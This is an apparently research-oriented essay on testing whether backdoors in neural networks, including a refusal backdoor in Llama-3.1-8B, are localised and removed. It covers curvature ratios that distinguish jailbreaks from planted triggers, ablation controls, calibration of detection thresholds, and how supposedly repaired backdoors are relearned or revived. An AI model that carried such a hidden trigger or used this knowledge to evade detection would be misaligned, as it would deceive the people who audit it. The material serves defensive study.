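Strings that work but aren't the planted trigger are often generic jailbreaks, which make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Hughes and colleagues propose telling jailbreaks and triggers apart by how each affects the connection between the input and the weights responsible for refusal.

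They first measure how strongly the model represents refusal. Let B(θ, x) be the component of the residual stream along a "refusal direction", where θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. They then take the mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the strongest such effect for any small change of a given size. For a candidate string c, the curvature ratio is

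ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) ÷ σ₁(input without c).

As a simple example, suppose B = θx(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the refusal pathway that a string shuts off. If s is held fixed, the mixed derivative is 1 − s. A trigger that shuts off 80% of the pathway then has a ratio of 0.2, while a jailbreak that lowers refusal without shutting off any of the pathway has a ratio of 1.

In their description of the method, Hughes and colleagues flag a string if ρ is at most 0.70. In their results, they instead use a limit of 0.80 and also require an attack success rate of at least 30%. They report that the test with these later limits removes most of the misleading strings and keeps nearly all the planted triggers.

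This result is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper doesn't give the number of strings on each side of the limit, and its plot averages the planted triggers over several attacks, which could hide a trigger that failed the test. The evidence also covers only backdoored models, so we don't know how often the test would flag a harmless phrase in a clean one. It is also unclear why a jailbreak should leave the refusal pathway intact. A jailbreak that suppressed refusal directly would presumably lower the ratio too.

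The test also can't isolate a trigger when related phrases set off the same backdoor. One backdoor was trained on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" and tested with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with attack success rates of up to 97%. These phrases had curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, well below either limit.

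The model seems to have learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politician" than to any particular name. The low ratios correctly indicate a backdoor, but they can't show which phrases the attacker used. The broad trigger also complicates the swap test. A defender who replaced "Joe Biden" with "Barack Obama", a seemingly harmless substitute, would see the attack continue and might conclude that the model was fragile in general.

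## How is a test of reliance run from start to finish?

A test of reliance needs inputs with and without the trigger. If the defender only suspects a trigger, perhaps because a scanner proposed it, the first step is to measure its attack success rate (ASR) on inputs from several classes in the suspect model and, if possible, a matched clean model.

Before looking at any units, the researcher then writes down whether the claim is that they are active, necessary or sufficient, because evidence of activity is easily mistaken for evidence of necessity. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, the method looks for words on which fine-tuning changed a language model's early layers unusually strongly. It identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Yet restoring every weight the method reads to its value before fine-tuning left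 ASR at 97%, so the attack didn't need the changes that revealed its trigger.

A claim of necessity should also state the unit, the largest number of units allowed and the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy. A test can disprove "at most 20 of the 1,000 channels, with a loss of at most two percentage points of clean accuracy" more easily than "a small number of channels", which can fit almost any result. A set that stops the attack may still include units that contribute nothing. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) uses the term minimality for the property that every unit in the set matters, and treats it as independent of necessity and sufficiency.

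### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Networks A and B each have 1,000 channels and sort images into ten classes, and a small patch makes both answer "car". The claim is that removing at most 20 channels brings ASR down to the level of an unpoisoned network, at a cost of at most two points of clean accuracy. The test has six steps:

1. Divide the test images into three groups, each with clean and triggered versions.
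2. On the first group, rank the channels by their contribution to the attack.
3. On the second group, ablate the top 5, 10, 20, 100 and 200 channels, replacing each channel's output with its average on clean images. Plot ASR and clean accuracy against the number removed.
4. Repeat step 3 with 99 random sets of each size, taking as many channels from each layer as the ranked set does.
5. Repeat the ranking and the ablation on a matched clean model.
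6. Choose a number of channels from the curve and measure the result again on the third group.

The third group matters because choosing the best point on a curve favours lucky results. The size of each group also matters, because an ASR of 50% measured on only 40 triggered images has a standard error of eight percentage points.

Each cell in the table gives ASR first and clean accuracy second. The random columns are averages over the 99 sets.

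| Channels removed | A, ranked | A, random | B, ranked | B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% / 93% | 98% / 93% | 97% / 93% | 97% / 93% |
| 5 | 61% / 93% | 98% / 93% | 96% / 93% | 97% / 93% |
| 10 | 4% / 92% | 98% / 93% | 94% / 92% | 97% / 93% |
| 20 | 1% / 92% | 97% / 92% | 88% / 90% | 96% / 92% |
| 100 | 1% / 85% | 94% / 86% | 52% / 71% | 91% / 85% |
| 200 | 1% / 64% | 85% / 70% | 12% / 38% | 70% / 68% |

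Suppose the matched clean model calls 1% of patched images cars. Removing 20 channels brings network A down to that level and lowers its accuracy by one point, so the claim holds. Removing the 20 top-ranked channels from the clean model also lowers its accuracy by one point, which suggests that the ranking doesn't simply pick out channels that every network needs. If 90 channels have to be removed before network A stops recognising real cars, the trigger also relies on fewer channels than an ordinary class does.

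Network B fails the test. Its ASR is still 88% after 20 channels are removed, and by the time ASR falls to 12%, clean accuracy is down to 38%. Li and Subramani's measure of necessity, which compares the ranked set with random ones, would be (70 − 12) ÷ 97, or 0.60, for 200 channels. That score is misleadingly high, because removing the ranked set lowered clean accuracy by 55 points, while removing the random sets lowered it by only 25.

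The result for network B doesn't prove that its backdoor is spread out, because the ranking may be poor. The researcher should try at least one other ranking and a search for whole sets of channels. Even then, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. One successful set is enough to support the claim about network A, but nobody can test all of the roughly 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of network B's 1,000 channels.

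The 99 random sets allow a simple significance test. If the ranked set were no better than a random one, it would have a 1% chance of giving the lowest ASR of all 100 sets. The example tests five sizes, so a researcher who wants a 5% error rate overall should use a 1% threshold for each size, which is the strictest that 99 random sets allow.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) develop tests of this kind for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They point out that how hard a test is to pass depends on the choice of random sets. They use their three strictest tests to check whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it destroys all the task-relevant information, and whether each of its connections matters more than one added at random. Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained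 models, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none, although all four did much better than random circuits. A real backdoor may therefore fall between networks A and B.

Testing whether the 20 channels are sufficient for the backdoor takes a different experiment. One option is to remove the other 980 channels from network A, but the reduced network might then answer "car" to every image, which would give an ASR of 100% with or without the trigger. The researcher therefore has to run it on clean images too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, avoids ablating everything outside a component because it is hard to define what "everything outside" should include. Activation patching of the 20 channels disturbs the network less.

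### Giving random units the same chance

Random sets are a fair comparison only if they get the same treatment as the chosen set. Wang and Veitch (2025) show how much this matters in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* From a language model's 1,024 attention heads, they picked the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each head's output made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, and the difference was highly significant.

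Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads instead of using a fixed vector. Random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The first comparison had shown only that the fixed vectors suited the chosen heads better. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the related point that changing a behaviour by editing a component doesn't show that the edit had to be made there.

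This problem is more serious for methods that train a mask, insert a vector or retrain selected units than for plain ablation, where only the choice of units can be optimised. A researcher who trains a mask to isolate a backdoor circuit could run the search again with those units excluded. If the second search finds another circuit that works just as well, there is no more reason to locate the backdoor in the first circuit than in the second.

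### A low ASR from a broken model

An ASR of zero is easy to reach by destroying the model. *SafeSeek* gives a clear example from an experiment that ran its mask search without the straight-through estimator, which normally allows training with every unit fully on or fully off. Without it, the masks could take values between zero and one during training, and rounding them afterwards produced a model that had not been tested during training. The table compares the search with and without the estimator on the refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and guessing on MMLU scores about 25%.

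| | With the estimator | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Units removed | 0.42% | 0.10% |
| ASR, same dataset | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, new data | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Overlap with normal answers on triggered requests | 52.7% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 67.2% | 25.9% |

The last three rows show that the broken model could no longer do anything useful, and the researchers attributed its low ASR to this collapse. The first three rows alone would make it look like the better model, because it has a lower ASR after fewer units were removed.

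In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a similar failure in ChatGLM, a language model with six billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made it label film reviews as negative, then tried to repair it by retraining the neurons that a localisation method had flagged. The attack success rate fell to zero, but so did clean accuracy. Random guessing between the two labels would have scored about 50%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable labels.

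It is safer to measure clean performance on at least one demanding task, and to check that answers to triggered inputs look normal again.

### A low ASR from strict scoring

A test can also miss a backdoor that still works. This happened with exact matching after Yu and colleagues removed 32 attention heads from Llama-2. In the replication of that experiment, 58 of the 256 answers reworded the fixed refusal, and exact matching does not count reworded refusals.

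The replication proposed a measure based on whether the answers are useful again:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair ÷ share expected without the trigger).

Suppose that every answer would be good without the trigger, and that after a repair half the answers to triggered requests are refusals in new words. Exact matching gives an ASR of 0%, while the behavioural measure gives 50%. The behavioural measure requires judging which answers are good. In a manual check of 280 answers, the judging model was 95.4% accurate, about the same as the human checker.

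The behavioural measure is also flawed, because it counts any damage to the model as a surviving backdoor. The broken *SafeSeek* model would presumably score close to 100%. Computing the same ratio on clean inputs helps distinguish damage from a surviving backdoor. If good answers become rare on clean inputs too, the repair has damaged the model. If they become rare only on triggered inputs, the backdoor is probably still active.

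### A threshold from one training recipe

Detection methods need a threshold for what counts as suspicious, and defenders usually set it with models known to be clean. For example, the search for trigger words in fine-tuned weights starts with the difference ΔW between the suspect model's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned model. For each word, it uses the length of ΔW·x to measure how strongly this difference acts on the word's internal representation x. It converts that length to a standard score, using the average and spread for the same word across pairs of clean models. The method flags a model as suspicious if its highest score exceeds the highest from a separate group of clean models.

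With this rule, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports two false alarms among six clean models. Those two models were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. The models used to set the threshold all had the same learning rate, so the threshold reflected only the normal variation within one training recipe.

A model whose weights changed less can look more suspicious, probably because all fine-tuned versions of a model shift its weights partly in the same directions. Subtracting one ordinary fine-tuned model from another cancels these shared shifts. But if the suspect's weights have moved only a quarter as far, the subtraction leaves a remainder that looks like an unusual change.

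Both false alarms disappeared when each model's weight changes were rescaled to the typical size for clean models before the subtraction. The method still detected every backdoored model in that run. However, rescaling corrects only for the size of the changes, and a suspect model could also differ in its data, optimiser or length of training.

The number of clean models also matters. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean models, another clean model trained the same way has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, or one in six with five models. For one architecture in the study, the threshold was set from a single clean model, so half of new clean models would be expected to exceed it. A test of reliance that uses a single matched clean model has the same limitation, and several clean models, trained with different seeds and settings, are much better than one.

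### Calibrating on neurons that are known

Nobody knows which neurons an ordinary poisoned network uses for its trigger, so there is no direct way to check a ranking of neurons. Xiao and colleagues therefore built 1,654 image classifiers with backdoors in neurons they chose. For each classifier, they started with a clean network and selected one or two neurons in every layer, or 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer's neurons. For three of their four attacks, they then trained only those neurons and the final classification layer on poisoned data. For the fourth, they trained a small separate network to detect the trigger and replaced the selected neurons with it.

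They score a localisation method by comparing the neurons it names with the planted ones:

score = (weight of the planted neurons found × number planted) ÷ number of neurons in either set,

where each planted neuron's weight is its share of their total contribution to the attack. For example, suppose there are ten planted neurons and a method names ten, of which six are correct and carry 80% of the weight. The two sets contain 14 different neurons, so the score is 0.8 × 10 ÷ 14, or 57%.

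The table gives the average scores of the four methods designed for backdoors, taken over four architectures on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the approximate score expected from picking the right number of neurons at random in every layer.

| Method | One or two per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
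| *Neural Cleanse* (response to the trigger) | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| *Fine-Pruning* (inactivity on clean images) | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Random choice | under 1% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

Channel Lipschitz pruning is very accurate at locating a backdoor that occupies one or two neurons per layer, but not much better than chance when the backdoor occupies a fifth of the network. A researcher who used only this method could therefore miss a larger backdoor and wrongly conclude that it has no definite location. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) is less accurate on the smallest backdoors, but its accuracy varies much less with backdoor size.

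The two activation methods did badly partly because they examined only the second-to-last layer, while the planted neurons were in every layer. Xiao and colleagues gave the other methods the number of neurons to identify in each layer, which a defender would not know.

The database also shows what an ablation curve looks like when the ranking is perfect. Pruning exactly the planted neurons lowered ASR by about 95 points on average for both the smallest and the largest backdoors. Clean accuracy hardly changed for the smallest but fell by 46 points for the largest. A backdoor spread over 20% of the neurons can therefore give a result like network B's even when the researcher removes exactly the right ones. For the largest backdoors, retraining those neurons on clean images instead lowered ASR by 90 points without reducing clean accuracy, so it is a useful second test when ablation does too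 much damage.

We can't tell from these networks whether ordinary poisoning concentrates a backdoor, because Xiao and colleagues built the concentration in. They confined the training to selected neurons and kept a network only if switching those neurons off lowered ASR by more than 50 points, as happened in about 63% of their attempts. The database is useful for testing measurement methods, but a method that does well on it could still do badly on a backdoor that training was free to place anywhere.

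### Relearning after repair

Suppose ablating a set of units lowers ASR to the level of a clean model and leaves clean accuracy intact, while ablating random sets has no such effect. This establishes that the attack needed the ablated units, but the rest of the network may still hold much of the backdoor.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for such remains by trying to teach repaired networks the backdoor again. They retrained each network for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which at most ten carried the trigger and the target label. As a control, they did the same to a network that had never had a backdoor. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 networks repaired with ANP:

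| Attack | Triggered images in retraining | ASR after ANP | ASR after retraining | Clean network after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 5 | 4.24% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Blend (noise mixed into the image) | 1 | 0.30% | 54.93% | 8.12% |
| SSBA (faint trigger that varies by image) | 10 | 0.44% | 82.74% | 1.26% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 2 | 0.92% | 97.92% | 1.33% |

Training on five patched images fully restored the patch backdoor in the repaired networks but did not teach the clean network to respond to the patch. The repaired networks must therefore have kept something that made the trigger easier to learn. The control works only with very few triggered images. Min and colleagues note that ten patched images would have raised the clean network's ASR considerably, and the comparison would then reveal little about what the repaired network had kept.

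Removing a backdoor can leave behind the part of the network that detects the trigger. Xiao and colleagues tested VGG-13 networks with one or two planted neurons per layer. Pruning the neurons that *Neural Cleanse* identified in the second-to-last layer lowered ASR by 85 points. Retraining the same neurons lowered it by less than two points, which they attribute to the planted neurons in other layers. The signal had to pass through the pruned neurons, but most of the backdoor was in earlier layers. A network repaired by pruning would only have to relearn the last step for the backdoor to work again.

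Relearning is harder to interpret if retraining can change the pruned neurons, because it could switch them back on. The backdoor could then return even if those neurons had held all of it. A stricter test would keep the pruned neurons at zero throughout and apply the same ablation and retraining to a matched clean model.

A repair can pass the relearning test. When Min and colleagues retrained backdoored networks on triggered images with the *correct* labels, ASR stayed below 5% for all four attacks even after they tried to restore the backdoor. To see why, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with the repaired weights, W₁, as (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁. For the repair that used correctly labelled images, the backdoor stayed inactive until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. For other repairs, ASR passed 20% at mixtures closer to half and half, so a small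 change to the weights during retraining could restore the backdoor.

They also tried to revive backdoors by adding a faint computed pattern to triggered images, leaving the repaired networks unchanged. The first version of this attack also fooled the clean network, so its success on the repaired networks was not evidence that a backdoor had survived. They then penalised patterns that also fooled the network repaired with correct labels, which stood in for a clean one. The new patterns raised ASR by 66 points on average in the repaired networks and had little effect on the clean network.
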